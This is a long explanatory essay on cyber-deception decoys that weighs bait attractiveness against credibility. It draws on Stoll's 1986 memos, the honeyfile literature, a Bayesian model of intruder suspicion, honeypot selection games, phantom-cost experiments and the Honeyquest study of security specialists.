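# The trade-off between bait attractiveness and credibility in cyber deception

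## What a decoy has to do, and where the tension lies

Cyber deception means planting fake objects, called decoys, in a computer system to catch, delay or study intruders. A decoy may be a file, a password, a patient's record or a complete machine. No legitimate user needs a decoy, so if somebody opens a fake file, the defender has a strong hint that an intruder is at work.

Decoys are usually meant to catch an intruder who is already inside the network. The intruder has obtained an employee's password, or is a disloyal employee, and is looking for something to steal, such as customer records, product designs or the keys to other machines. Such people are hard to spot because they log in with genuine credentials and use the system's own tools (gHale, *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies*, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued its first guidance on decoys in September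 2026 with this problem in mind. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) quotes an agency official recommending decoys as a cheap and reliable way to detect someone already inside. Few organisations use them yet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has run trials with 121 organisations, also found the industry's vocabulary so inconsistent that buyers struggle to tell what vendors are offering, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*.

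### Honeypots, honeyfiles and honeytokens

A honeypot is a decoy computer or service. A honeyfile is a decoy file, such as a text file called "passwords.txt" with nothing of value inside, that raises an alarm when somebody opens or copies it. A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a fake password or access key, that raises an alarm when somebody uses it.

In a 2003 article for Symantec, the security researcher Lance Spitzner described a way to combine a honeytoken with a honeypot. The defender leaves an email in the chief financial officer's mailbox, apparently from the security help desk, that gives an address and a new username and password for the financial database. The address leads to a honeypot, a server with no real accounts on it, and the login is a honeytoken. As soon as anybody connects, the defender knows that someone is reading senior management's mail. If each executive's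 mailbox contains a different password, the defender also knows whose mail was read.

Spitzner's other well-known example is a hospital record for a patient named John F. Kennedy. There is no such patient, so no doctor or nurse has a reason to look up the record, but an employee browsing for interesting patients will probably open it first. The name is the bait, the feature of a decoy that makes somebody want it. The name is also a little odd, since an employee who stopped to think might wonder why the database includes a president who died in 1963.

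### From Stoll's memos to "passwords.txt"

The first known use of decoys on a computer network followed a break-in at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California in August 1986. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer turned computer investigator, and his colleagues at the laboratory decided to let the intruder stay and to print out everything he typed. Over the next ten months they watched him attack about 450 computers and enter more than 30, many of them military, searching for words such as "nuclear", "norad" and "sdi" (the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defence programme). His connections were too short for telephone technicians to trace him further than a German city.

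They needed to keep him on the line. Stoll (1988), in *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, describes the solution. Later accounts speak of fake classified documents, but what Stoll describes is a set of fictitious memos on how computers would support SDI research, all invented and full of government jargon. With them went a mailing list and form letters offering further documents by post from a secretary who did not exist. Stoll's team put the files on an obscure machine, set the permissions so that only their owner and the system manager could read them, and attached alarms. The intruder, who had given himself a system manager's powers, came across them while rummaging and spent more than an hour reading. The technicians finished the trace. Some months later a letter reached the nonexistent secretary from somebody in the United States who wanted to join the mailing list. (In the Los Angeles Times'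 *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*, Stoll credits his girlfriend with the idea of a trap.)

This intruder was wary. He checked who else was logged on, disconnected if he saw a system manager, and searched the laboratory's email for signs that anyone had noticed him. He still read the memos. Stoll had months of printouts showing exactly what the man wanted, and he put the memos behind a lock, roughly as one would expect of genuine papers on missile defence. This is a single case, and although file names matter a good deal for bait, Stoll never says what he named the files, as Timmer, Liebowitz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Honeyfile Camouflage*.

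In *Honeyfiles*, Yuill, Zappe and colleagues (2004) turned Stoll's improvisation into an automated alarm system for the users of a file server. A user picks a file in their own storage space and registers it with the server. The server monitors all file access and, when someone opens a registered file, emails the user the file's name and the network address of the computer that opened it. Because the alarm runs on the server, an intruder who has taken over the user's workstation cannot easily find or disable it. Yuill and colleagues conceded that not every user would have the time or skill to use the system.

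This scheme depends mainly on file names. Yuill and colleagues thought "passwords.txt" would entice most hackers, and they also suggested manuals and security instructions, such as "customer-accounts-system.pdf". To keep the file's owner from opening it by accident, they proposed a name that looks strange only to the owner. Somebody who keeps no partial lists of passwords, for example, will recognise "complete-passwords.txt" as the fake. Intruders who copy entire directories need no bait, so for them Yuill and colleagues proposed an unappealing name, "sysrun1.dll", which blends in with the other files and is copied along with them.

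Yuill and colleagues tested the system on three students with security skills, who broke into a server stocked with error reports and manuals for a mainframe. Each student set off at least one honeyfile, but none found the server very interesting or searched it very diligently. The researchers concluded that honeyfiles work better near the top of the directory tree, where a search begins. The trial shows that the mechanism works, but with only three participants and no comparison between file names, it cannot show whether an alluring name attracts more intruders than a plain one, let alone whether it ever deters them.

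### Three properties of a decoy

The vocabulary that researchers still use comes largely from *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, a 2009 paper on decoys against disloyal insiders. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues asked what a decoy must be like to catch somebody and formally defined several properties, three of which matter here.

Credibility, which they call believability, is how far the target takes the decoy for a genuine object. They define it through a test. Take the decoy and one document drawn at random from the genuine ones, show both to a judge, and ask the judge to pick the genuine one. The decoy is perfect when

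Pr[the judge picks the genuine document] = 1/2,

which is what the judge would achieve by tossing a coin. If judges pick correctly 70 per cent of the time, something about the decoy is giving it away. Bowen and colleagues borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a perfect cipher leaves an eavesdropper no better off than guessing, and they doubted that anyone could build a perfect decoy in practice.

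The test differs from an intruder's situation in two ways. The judge knows that exactly one of the two documents is fake, whereas an intruder may not have thought of decoys. The judge can also use only the documents' contents, whereas an intruder sees where a file is stored and what surrounds it. Timmer and colleagues therefore separate realism, which depends on the document alone, from camouflage, which depends on its surroundings. For example, a flawless fake tax return is still realistic in a folder of source code, but it is poorly camouflaged there.

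Attractiveness is how much the target wants the decoy, given the target's goals. Bowen and colleagues call it enticingness and measure it by choice. A document is enticing if the intruder picks it with a probability higher than 1/|M|, where |M| is the number of documents in the store. A decoy is enticing if the intruder is as likely to choose it as a genuine document of the kind they are after. *Bait and Snitch*, a later paper by Voris, Jermyn and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, loosened this to a probability "at least equal" to that of the genuine document. The looser definition includes decoys that are more tempting than anything genuine on the system, and the question at issue is whether those work better or worse.

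Conspicuousness is how easily the target notices the decoy, whether or not they want it. Bowen and colleagues measure it by counting the actions an intruder must take before the file comes into view. A file on the desktop needs none, so it is in view with probability 1. For a file inside nested folders, the probabilities of each step multiply. If the file is three folders deep and the intruder has an even chance of choosing the right folder each time, the chance of reaching it is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight.

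The properties are defined separately, and a decoy can have one without the others. A lunch menu on the desktop is conspicuous, but nobody wants it. Stoll's memos were hard to reach but, for that intruder, irresistible. In practice, though, a defender can adjust only a few things, and each affects several properties at once. The name "passwords.txt", for example, makes the file turn up in a search for "password" and makes it look worth having. It is also most of the evidence the intruder has for judging whether the file is genuine. Changing the name to make the file easier to find or more enticing may therefore make it less believable.

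A decoy must also avoid fooling legitimate users. Bowen and colleagues note that the more enticing or believable a decoy is, the more likely its owner is to mistake it for a document they were looking for. Each mistake triggers a false alarm, and a defender who gets enough of these will start ignoring alerts.

### Noticing, opening, using

A decoy can succeed when an intruder notices it, when they open it, and when they believe its contents and act on them. Its properties do not matter equally at each of these moments.

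Noticing depends on conspicuousness. A decoy that no intruder comes across catches nobody, however well its maker has forged it.

Whether an intruder opens a decoy file depends on how attractive it is and how credible it looks from the outside. Before opening it, the intruder sees only a directory entry with a name, location, size, owner and some dates. Yuill and colleagues thought this put the intruder at a serious disadvantage. A newcomer does not know what belongs in the file space, usually cannot check the entry against anything else, and can mostly learn what the file contains only by opening it, which sets off the alarm. The defender therefore has little to fake. *Decoy File*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's catalogue of defensive techniques, recommends making a decoy credible by adjusting properties such as its size, owner and dates. The dates need updating, because a file that supposedly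 gets daily use but has not changed for a year looks wrong. Yuill and colleagues concede, however, that an intruder who records the owner's keystrokes can learn which files the owner really uses and open only those.

Whether an intruder uses a decoy depends on how credible its contents are. This may hardly matter for a honeyfile, because opening it sets off the alarm before the intruder can judge the contents. Bowen and colleagues concluded that a very interesting name may catch more insiders than convincing text. Credibility matters a great deal for a honeytoken such as a fake password, which triggers an alarm only when somebody tries it. The intruder can check it first, like the moderately capable insider Bowen and colleagues describe, who looks up whether the person named in a fake account exists. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) analyses the same problem using economics and finds that checking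 a key is worth most when the intruder is only just confident enough in it to use it. Stoll also needed credible contents, because an intruder who saw through his memos in a minute would have tripped the alarm but hung up before the technicians finished tracing the call.

### The claim

Bowen and colleagues wanted decoys with more of all three properties, provided they did not get in the way of legitimate users. But past some point, the claim goes, fewer intruders touch bait as it becomes more attractive, because they suspect it. Suspicion here means the probability that an intruder assigns to an object being a trap. If so, a curve of the share of intruders who touch a decoy against its attractiveness would rise, peak and then fall. *Honeyquest* (2024), a questionnaire study of how people react to decoys, gives similar advice, that decoys should be "neither too obvious nor too camouflaged".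 Its respondents often recognised a file called "passwords.txt", one of the obvious items, as a trap.

This is a hypothesis, and it holds only if several things are true at once. The intruder has to be choosing among files, since one who copies whole directories will take the decoy with everything else. The intruder must also have considered that some files might be decoys, and must stand to lose something they care about by setting one off. Even then, suspicion has to grow faster than desire, because an intruder who thinks a file is probably a trap may still open it if the contents seem valuable enough. Timmer and colleagues expect conspicuous files named after passwords or credit cards to suit somebody browsing for whatever turns up, but they think a more sophisticated intruder looking for particular information is unlikely to fall for an obvious fake.

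A tempting find can also fit its surroundings. Stoll's intruder regularly searched ordinary files for passwords that people had left in them, and this worked remarkably well. Gans cites a 2023 investigation that found 1,681 working credentials in public code repositories, giving access to 723 organisations. An intruder who knows that people are this careless has less reason to distrust a lucky find.

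To support the claim, an experiment has to show that people noticed the more attractive decoy, suspected it more, and left it alone for that reason. A drop in touches alone would not be enough, since the intruder may have overlooked the file or already have what it seemed to offer. The defender can still benefit when intruders avoid a decoy. Yuill and colleagues compare honeyfiles to landmines because hackers who know that some are present become slow and cautious, and may give up on the real files too.

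## Why a valuable find can look like a trap

An intruder who suspects a trap compares how often a defender would leave a given object where it was found with how often a genuine user would. Value alone therefore does not make an object suspicious. The patient database is probably the most valuable thing on a hospital's network, but intruders expect a hospital to have one. A file called "passwords.txt" may look odd because defenders plant such files and careful users do not keep them.

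### Suspicion as a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, turns this comparison into a number. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 of the 10,000 files on a group of similar servers are decoys. Suppose also that 5 per cent of decoys are named "passwords.txt", but only one genuine file in 2,000 is. Then 25 decoys have that name, along with an average of 4.75 of the 9,500 genuine files. An intruder who finds a "passwords.txt" should therefore put the chance that it is a trap at 25 out of 29.75, or 84 per cent.

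The general formula is

p = πd / (πd + (1 − π)r)

In this formula, p is the intruder's suspicion after looking at the file, and π, the prior, is the share of files the intruder expects to be decoys before looking. d is how often the file's features occur among decoys, and r, the base rate, is how often they occur among genuine files. The features are whatever the intruder can see from outside, including how easily the file turned up.

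The file's value does not appear in the formula. It affects suspicion only through the ratio d/r, because defenders like to make decoys look valuable, while genuine files that look so valuable and lie so open are rare. Writing the rule in terms of odds makes this easier to see:

p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × d / r

For "passwords.txt", d/r is 0.05/0.0005, or 100. Whatever odds of a trap the intruder started with, the name multiplies them by a hundred.

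What the intruder should do also depends on the stakes. Let V be what the file is worth if genuine, and L what the intruder loses by setting off an alarm, such as access that took weeks to get. Taking the file pays on average if

(1 − p)V > pL

A backup copy of a configuration file is a duller file than "passwords.txt". Such backups sometimes contain a password, and they look like the clutter that builds up on any server.

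| | "passwords.txt" | Configuration backup |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency among decoys (d) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Base rate among genuine files (r) | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
| Value if genuine (V) | 10 | 4 |
| Loss if caught (L) | 5 | 5 |
| Suspicion when π = 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Expected value when π = 0.05 | −2.6 | +2.1 |
| Suspicion when π = 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| Expected value when π = 0.001 | +8.6 | +4.0 |

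How suspicious a tempting file looks depends on how common the intruder thinks decoys are. If the name "passwords.txt" is a hundred times as common among decoys as among real files, an intruder who thinks one file in twenty is a decoy should put the chance that "passwords.txt" is a decoy at about 84%. That intruder leaves it alone and opens the backup instead. For an intruder who thinks only one file in a thousand is a decoy, the chance is about 9%, which is low enough to open "passwords.txt" first.

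With these numbers, the two files are equally good bait when π is about 0.7 per cent. Between 0.7 and 2 per cent, "passwords.txt" is still worth opening, but the backup is better. Above 2 per cent only the backup is worth the risk, and above about 14 per cent neither is.

The habits of genuine users matter as much as the intruder's expectations. If π stays at 5 per cent but the staff are ten times as careless, so that one genuine file in 200 is named "passwords.txt", suspicion drops from 0.84 to 0.34, the expected value rises to +4.8, and the blatant file is again the better bait. Whether a name is too tempting therefore depends on the organisation. "passwords.txt" may be a poor choice at a bank with strict password rules and a very good one at a small firm where half the staff keep their passwords in a text file.

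The two formulas also show when more attractive bait will catch fewer people. Put together, they tell the intruder to take the file if

V / L > π / (1 − π) × d / r

Raising the bait's value raises the left side in proportion, so the intruder is put off only if d/r rises by a larger factor. In the example, "passwords.txt" is worth 2.5 times as much as the backup, but its d/r is 20 times as high (100 compared with 5). If d/r had only doubled, "passwords.txt" would have been the better bait for any intruder willing to open either file.

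Real intruders don't know these quantities. They have to guess d from experience and from the many things defenders publish. Yuill and colleagues recommended "passwords.txt" in 2004, and every defender who has followed that advice has raised d a little. The loss L also varies greatly between intruders. A disloyal employee may lose a job and go to prison, whereas someone working from abroad through a hijacked machine may lose only that machine. When L is close to zero, almost any file is worth opening, and suspicion only affects which one the intruder opens first.

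### When the intruder knows how defenders think

The example fixes d, but defenders choose it. If they always make their decoys look like the most valuable thing on the network, intruders who learn this will discount whatever looks most valuable. Defenders can then do better by faking something else, at least until intruders learn that too.

*Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012) models the choice of how valuable a honeypot should look as a game between a defender and an attacker. The network contains some real servers, each with a value for its importance. A customer database might be a 4 and an ordinary desktop machine a 1. The defender adds a fixed number of honeypots and decides what value each will appear to have. The attacker then sees all the values, in no particular order, and picks one server to attack. The attacker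 gains the server's value if it is real and nothing if it is a honeypot, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

Píbil and colleagues give the example of a network with two real servers, worth 4 and 3, to which the defender adds a honeypot that appears to be worth 5. A naive attacker attacks the honeypot. A more sophisticated one reasons that the apparent 5 is "too good to be true" and attacks the server worth 4.

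The smallest version of the game is simple enough to solve by hand. It has one real server, worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and one honeypot, which can look like either. Without the honeypot, the attacker would gain 1.5 on average.

Suppose first that the defender always makes the honeypot look like a 2. A greedy attacker always goes for the highest value. If the real server is a 1, this attacker chooses the honeypot. If it is a 2, the two servers look identical and the attacker guesses right half the time. The average gain across both cases is 0.5. An attacker who knows the defender's habit gains 1 on average, because whenever a 1 and a 2 appear together, the 2 must be the honeypot.

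If the defender instead makes the honeypot a copy of the real server, the attacker always faces two identical servers and has to guess. The attacker's average gain is then 0.75, however clever the attacker is, and no other strategy guarantees the defender a better result. The most tempting honeypot is therefore better than the copy against a greedy attacker, who gains 0.5 rather than 0.75, but worse against a shrewd one, who gains 1.

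Píbil and colleagues used a computer to solve larger games with five real servers, values from 1 to 4 and up to five honeypots. They compared three ways of setting the honeypots' values against an attacker who always responds optimally. A defender who always fakes the top value gains almost nothing from any honeypot after the first. Choosing values at random is slightly better. The best strategy is also random but uses optimized probabilities, and with it each additional honeypot keeps reducing the attacker's gain. The defender hardly ever fakes a server of value 1, since protecting such servers achieves little, and shifts some probability from the top values to lower ones as the number of honeypots grows. The results were much the same whether valuable servers were common or rare.

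They also find that, against a defender who plays the best strategy, the greedy attacker does exactly as well as the cleverest one. Such a defender spreads the fakes so that the most valuable-looking server is still worth attacking, and suspicion brings the attacker no advantage. An attacker gains by avoiding that server only if the defender has made too many fakes look that valuable. In terms of Bayes' rule, a good defender keeps d/r from growing too large at the top of the range.

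In a second version, the attacker can examine servers before attacking. Píbil and colleagues allowed three probes, each of which recognises a real server 90 per cent of the time and a honeypot 70 per cent of the time. The defender's best strategy is then to give honeypots the top value more often than in the version without probes. The researchers suspect this is because the attacker can better tell real servers from honeypots, which makes a valuable server that passes a probe so inviting that it needs more high-value honeypots to hide it.

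The defender can also influence π by choosing how many decoys to plant. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) models a defender who looks for the share of honeypots with the highest net payoff. If that share were 20 per cent, for example, a defender with 40 genuine machines would add 10 honeypots.

Attackers in these games know a great deal. In the honeypot selection game, the attacker knows how many honeypots there are and how valuable servers on such networks usually are, and can immediately see every server's apparent value. Hitting a honeypot loses the attacker nothing except the chance to attack something else, so the game has no L. The calculations show how a perfectly rational attacker would respond to bait that is too tempting. Experiments are needed to find out whether people reason this way when something looks too good.

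### Offers that are too generous

Psychologists have found a similar reaction in ordinary life. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. A phantom cost is a hidden drawback that someone imagines to explain why an offer is so good.

In the first experiment, a student walked around a university campus with a half-full box of cookies. He told people sitting alone that he had some left over, and either offered them one for free or offered to pay them two dollars to eat one. Of the people offered a free cookie, 39.4 per cent ate it, compared with only 20.5 per cent of those also offered money. Many of those offered money said afterwards that they thought something was wrong with the cookies.

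The wage experiments are closer to the question of bait because they varied the size of the offer. Vonasch and colleagues asked people to imagine being construction workers who normally earned $15 an hour, and showed each a job advertisement offering between $5 and $960 an hour. Willingness to take the job rose until the wage reached $35 and then fell. On a scale from −10 to +10, it averaged 4.09 at the normal $15 and only 0.58 at $960. People said higher wages excited them more, but they also became more convinced that the job was dangerous or had some hidden downside, and this worry eventually outweighed the excitement. In Iran, where the job was cleaning and normally paid 5,000 toman an hour, willingness peaked at 10,000 and was lower at 100,000 than at the normal wage.

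The claim about bait predicts this curve. It also predicts the cause, a belief in hidden drawbacks, which statistically accounted for much of people's reluctance. The curve peaked at around twice the normal wage, so an offer can be clearly better than usual before it starts to put people off.

People are more willing to accept a suspiciously good offer when something explains it. Vonasch and colleagues asked people to choose among three flights between Indonesian islands, two of which cost $235 and $275. When the third cost $205, willingness to take it averaged 5.26 on the same scale. When it cost $15, the average fell to −1.07, but it recovered to 1.44 when people read that the $15 airline had small, uncomfortable seats. The seats gave an innocent reason for the low price. In the terms of Bayes' rule, they raised r, because an honest airline might well sell bad seats cheaply. An innocent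 reason for a decoy's location should have the same effect, and making the bait harder to reach may supply one.

People also differ in how readily they suspect an offer. In another experiment, the construction job paid either the normal $15 or a modestly higher $22. People who scored high on a questionnaire about distrust saw more hidden drawbacks in the better-paid job. Among people who scored low, the increase was too small to be statistically significant. Distrust works rather like a high π, leading a wary person to a different conclusion from the same evidence.

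A later experiment found that a suspiciously low price can still attract more buyers. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car worth about $30,000. The seller, either a man named Tim or a robot, had listed it at $31,500 and offered it for either $29,900 or $5,000. People were much more suspicious of the $5,000 car, and their suspicion made them less likely to buy it, but more of them still chose to buy at that price. The odds of buying were 2.82 times as high at $5,000 as at $29,900 with the human seller, and 7.52 times as high with the robot.

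So a higher d/r does not have to win. A $30,000 car for $5,000 may be worth buying even if something is probably wrong with it. People may also have been bolder because they were not spending real money, although the wage experiments did not involve real money either, and generosity did backfire there.

A more awkward difference from a decoy is that someone openly makes these offers, and the recipient wonders what that person wants. Vonasch and colleagues think phantom costs arise from this attempt to infer motives, and they expect fewer of them when the offer comes from something that has none. Lebrun and colleagues' results fit this. People rated the robot as far less self-interested than Tim (2.77 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale) and were less suspicious of its large discount. But they also suspected the dealership's manager, who never appears in the scene.

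An intruder finds a file among thousands of others rather than being offered it, so they have to think of the defender before they can question the defender's motives. Once the defender comes to mind, the experiments on generous offers are a fair guide to how the intruder will react. The experiments are much less informative about how often intruders think of the defender at all. The participants were ordinary people who could turn down an offer and go on with their day, whereas an intruder has broken in to find something worth taking.

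### Why intruders may not suspect anything

Most of what an intruder finds on a network is real. Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021), in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, argue that this helps decoys because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. Intruders are used to real files and machines, so they tend to take decoys for real ones even when something does not fit.

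This is partly sensible, because if only one file in a thousand is a decoy, an intruder who assumes every file is genuine will be right 999 times out of a thousand. In the worked example, an intruder facing those odds who finds "passwords.txt" should still put the chance of a trap at only 9 per cent and open it.

The intruder is biased if they give the evidence too little weight. Suppose they try a password from the file and it fails. The password could be fake or expired, but an intruder who is sure the file is genuine will probably assume it has expired and try the next one. In the model, this intruder treats d/r as smaller than it is. A low π and an underestimated d/r both favour blatant bait, and an observer can't tell them apart because the intruder opens the file in either case.

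Walter and colleagues offer confirmation bias as background and do not measure it. Their experiment used learning programs that attacked a simulated network. Confirmation bias is a plausible account of people who have not yet thought about decoys, and it would explain why even Stoll's wary intruder never seems to have doubted the memos. One way to test this account is to raise π directly by warning intruders that a network contains decoys, as some experimenters have done.

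### Genuine finds that people doubted

Intruders need some suspicion to avoid being caught, but too much makes them walk away from something valuable. Two episodes from the Second World War show how this can happen.

In 1943 Elyesa Bazna, the valet of the British ambassador in Ankara, began photographing the ambassador's secret papers and selling the films to the Germans, who gave him the code name Cicero. The papers were genuine, but the Germans had good reason to wonder whether they were, because very few spies get such material and a British deception would have looked much the same.

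The Germans soon had a chance to check the documents. According to Bell, a popular historian of the affair, the first films indicated that the Allies meant to teach Bulgaria "a sharp lesson", and on 14 November heavy air raids on Sofia began, as the documents had predicted. This made Bazna more credible, but the Germans remained mistrustful. That was not foolish, because a deceiver may hand over some true information to be believed about the rest, which makes a correct prediction weaker evidence than it seems.

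The Germans kept buying the films, but Heatts judges in *Footnote to Cicero*, an article the CIA released in 1994, that they never fully used the information. A review of Richard Wires's history of the affair, reprinted in Levantine Heritage's *The Cicero Spy Affair*, says they first learned the word "Overlord", the code name for the Normandy landings, from Bazna and did not pursue it. Rasor goes further in a note on Wires's book in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, writing that German intelligence did not believe the details of the invasion.

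The Germans' failure to follow up the code name does not prove that they disbelieved it, and they may have had reasons besides suspicion. The same review says they learned a good deal about British policy towards Turkey. Still, the case shows that people can doubt a find and take it anyway. That is enough for a honeyfile to work, but not for a fake password, which the intruder has to try.

In the second episode, on 10 January 1940, a pilot's mistake led to a German aircraft crash-landing near Mechelen, in neutral Belgium. An officer on board was carrying plans for the German attack in the west. The accident was remarkably convenient, but the plans were genuine. They caused immediate alarm in Belgium, the Netherlands, France and Britain, although the Dutch commander-in-chief, Izaak Reijnders, did not believe the warning. The crisis subsided after the dates in the plans passed without an attack.

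The lack of an attack on the stated date was poor evidence that the papers were forged, because the Germans could also have postponed a genuine plan, which is what happened.

It is harder to say how much the doubt harmed the Allies. The Germans revised their plan several times after the crash and gradually moved the main attack south to the Ardennes. Historians disagree about whether the loss of the papers caused the change. Either way, the captured plans were out of date when the attack came in May, and an Allied commander who trusted them completely would have guarded the wrong part of the front.

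## How security specialists judged obvious and less obvious bait

In *Honeyquest* (2024), Mario Kahlhofer of the software company Dynatrace and three colleagues showed security specialists the kind of text an intruder sees on a computer system and asked which lines they would attack and which they would avoid as traps. The study is probably the most direct comparison so far of obvious and less obvious bait.

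The study's 47 participants were 35 security professionals, most of whom build security products for companies, and 12 people who played in hacking contests. Another 30 volunteers started the study but did not finish the eight warm-up screens, so the researchers discarded their answers.

Some of the 174 screens listed the files in a user's home directory. Others showed a web server's configuration file, the requests a browser had sent to a website, or the headers, lines of technical information that a server sends with a web page. The researchers took most of this material from real systems, including computers in their own laboratory and popular websites. Eighty screens, which they called neutral, had no decoys or known weaknesses. Another 23 contained a real weakness, such as an outdated version of the server software. The remaining 71 contained a decoy, usually a single line inserted into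 an ordinary screen. There were 25 kinds of decoy, 13 of them from earlier research.

Participants could mark any line as something they would exploit (or open, if it was a file), mark it as a trap they would avoid, or mark nothing. The researchers did not score the answers, and told participants that they often could not tell a weakness from a trap from the screen alone. Participants could stop whenever they liked, and half of them answered 59 screens or fewer. Together they gave 3,669 answers, typically taking about 19 seconds for each.

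### How often people took the bait

When a screen contained a decoy, participants marked it for exploitation in 37 per cent of their answers and as a trap in 15 per cent. In the remaining answers, nearly half, they marked only other lines or nothing.

Participants also marked traps in 9 per cent of their answers to neutral screens, which contained none. That figure counts a trap mark anywhere on the screen, whereas the 15 per cent for decoys counts only marks on the decoy itself. Comparing the two figures directly therefore greatly understates how well participants picked out decoys, though they still missed most of them.

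Participants marked real weaknesses for exploitation in 44 per cent of answers, somewhat more often than decoys. The researchers conclude that good decoys should imitate real weaknesses. This is sensible advice, but the gap does not show that participants could tell real from fake. Two file names appeared in both groups, and participants marked them for exploitation about equally often in each. For "private-key.pem" the rate was 66 per cent as a decoy and 67 per cent as a real weakness, and for "backup.tar.gz" it was 61 per cent both times. The overall gap probably comes from the other items in each group.

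### "passwords.txt" and its rivals

The table compares six decoys. The first five are files that could hold something an intruder wants, and the last is a web request whose address contains a username and password in plain text.

| Decoy | Answers | Would exploit | Took for a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| private-key.pem | 32 | 66% | about 22% |
| backup.tar.gz | 38 | 61% | under 15% |
| keys.json | 86 | 52% | 26% |
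| passwords.txt | 41 | 46% | 49% |
| config.ini | 45 | 38% | about 2% |
| Password in a web request | 28 | 54% | 36% |
| All file decoys | 443 | 42% | 21% |

(The published chart has no labels for shares below 15 per cent. The figure for "config.ini" is what the labelled shares leave over. Those for "private-key.pem" and "backup.tar.gz" are the reading that best fits the totals and the researchers' remark that "backup" drew fewer trap marks than "key".)

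"passwords.txt" aroused by far the most suspicion. In almost half of the answers, people noticed the file, took it for a trap and said they would leave it alone for that reason, which is what must happen for the claim about overly tempting bait to hold.

Although many participants suspected "passwords.txt", it caught slightly more people than the average file decoy, and more than "config.ini", which hardly anybody suspected. It did so because almost everybody reacted to it. Participants marked "passwords.txt" as either interesting or suspicious in 39 of 41 answers, compared with about 18 of 45 for "config.ini". The rest overlooked "config.ini" or did not find it interesting, and most of them marked something else on the screen. More participants passed over "config.ini" than suspected "passwords.txt".

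*Beyond Honeypots* (Kahlhofer, 2025), a talk for security practitioners, recommends using "backup.tar.gz" rather than "passwords.txt". The backup did draw much less suspicion, and a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It also drew more exploit marks, 61 per cent against 46, but with only about forty answers for each file, that gap could easily be due to chance. The case for the backup is therefore weaker than the talk suggests for a honeyfile, which only has to be opened. It is stronger if the defender also wants to avoid alerting people who don't open the file.

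*Honeyquest* draws the broader conclusion that bait should be neither too obvious nor too camouflaged, and the evidence is better for the second point. Bait catches few people if they do not recognise it as an opportunity, and participants rarely marked subtle decoys in web requests, such as the address of a logging service, either for exploitation (at most 14 per cent of answers) or as traps (at most 3 per cent).

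The evidence that bait can be too obvious is mixed. "private-key.pem" is obvious bait because its name identifies it as a private key, which anyone who works with servers knows can give access to other machines. It still had the highest exploit share of all 25 kinds of decoy, so obvious bait doesn't always put people off. "passwords.txt" must have a problem other than being obvious, or in addition to it.

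### Value, obviousness and oddness

A tempting file can differ from an ordinary one in several ways. Its value is what an intruder could gain from it if it were genuine. Its obviousness is how easily the intruder can see that value, for instance from the name. Its oddness is how rarely people see such files on genuine systems, or how badly it fits its surroundings. The password file is valuable, obvious and at least a little odd, so the results for that file alone can't show which of these made people suspicious.

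Other lines on the screens help to separate them, because participants could mark any line, not only the decoys. The next table gives the number of marks for some individual lines. Many lines appeared on several screens, so the balance between the two kinds of mark is more informative than the totals, which partly reflect how often people saw each line.

| Line | What it is | Exploit marks | Trap marks |
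|---|---|---|---|
| .ssh | Folder for keys used to log in to other machines | 58 | 1 |
| .bash_history | Record of the commands a user has typed | 39 | 0 |
| X-DevToken | Decoy header with what looks like a developer's access token | 76 | 27 |
| passwords.txt | Decoy file, in one of its two listings | 10 | 17 |
| .sudo_as_admin_successful | Empty file that Ubuntu Linux creates automatically | 14 | 22 |
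| X-Bacon | Header with a joke about penguin bacon | 7 | 25 |
| X-Geek | Header with a joke about a "penguin-powered server" | 6 | 27 |

High value alone does not seem to make people suspicious. Across all the listings, folders named ".ssh" received 260 exploit marks and no more than seven trap marks. Files named ".bash_history", which often contain passwords that somebody typed by mistake, received 151 exploit marks and no trap marks. Specialists know how valuable these are, but they also know that nearly every Linux user has them. One participant said such files are "always interesting" wherever they turn up. In terms of Bayes' rule, they are so common on real systems that finding one is almost no evidence of a trap.

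An object can look suspicious without being valuable. The two joke headers were written by people who ran real websites and offer an intruder nothing, yet participants marked the penguin joke as a trap as often as the fake developer token, and more often than any other line in the study. The empty Ubuntu file is also genuine, and it is extremely common. It probably drew suspicion because some participants had never noticed it, and "sudo as admin successful" sounds like something a defender might invent. Suspicion depends on how rare the intruder thinks an object is, and even a specialist can be wrong about that.

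In the earlier paper *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007) suggested protecting ordinary computers by making them look like honeypots, so that intruders would go elsewhere. The clues they proposed, such as too few files, file names of about the same length, and old modification dates that are nearly identical, make a machine look odd but no more valuable.

The joke headers are still hard to explain with the Bayesian account, because defenders have little reason to plant jokes about penguins. Perhaps participants reasoned that somebody must have put the line there on purpose. They may also have used the trap mark for anything they found strange and did not want to touch. Because they knew the study contained traps, they were likely to suspect a line they could not explain. An intruder on a real network might have scrolled past it.

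Obviousness is the hardest of the three to assess. The best comparison is between two web requests, one containing a password in plain text and the other a password hash, a scrambled form that an attacker would normally have to crack before using it. The hash is worth less to an attacker and is less obvious as bait. Participants marked it for exploitation in nine of 12 answers and as a trap in at most one, whereas the plain password got 15 exploit marks and ten trap marks in 28 answers. This suggests that making bait less obvious reduces suspicion, although 12 answers are very few.

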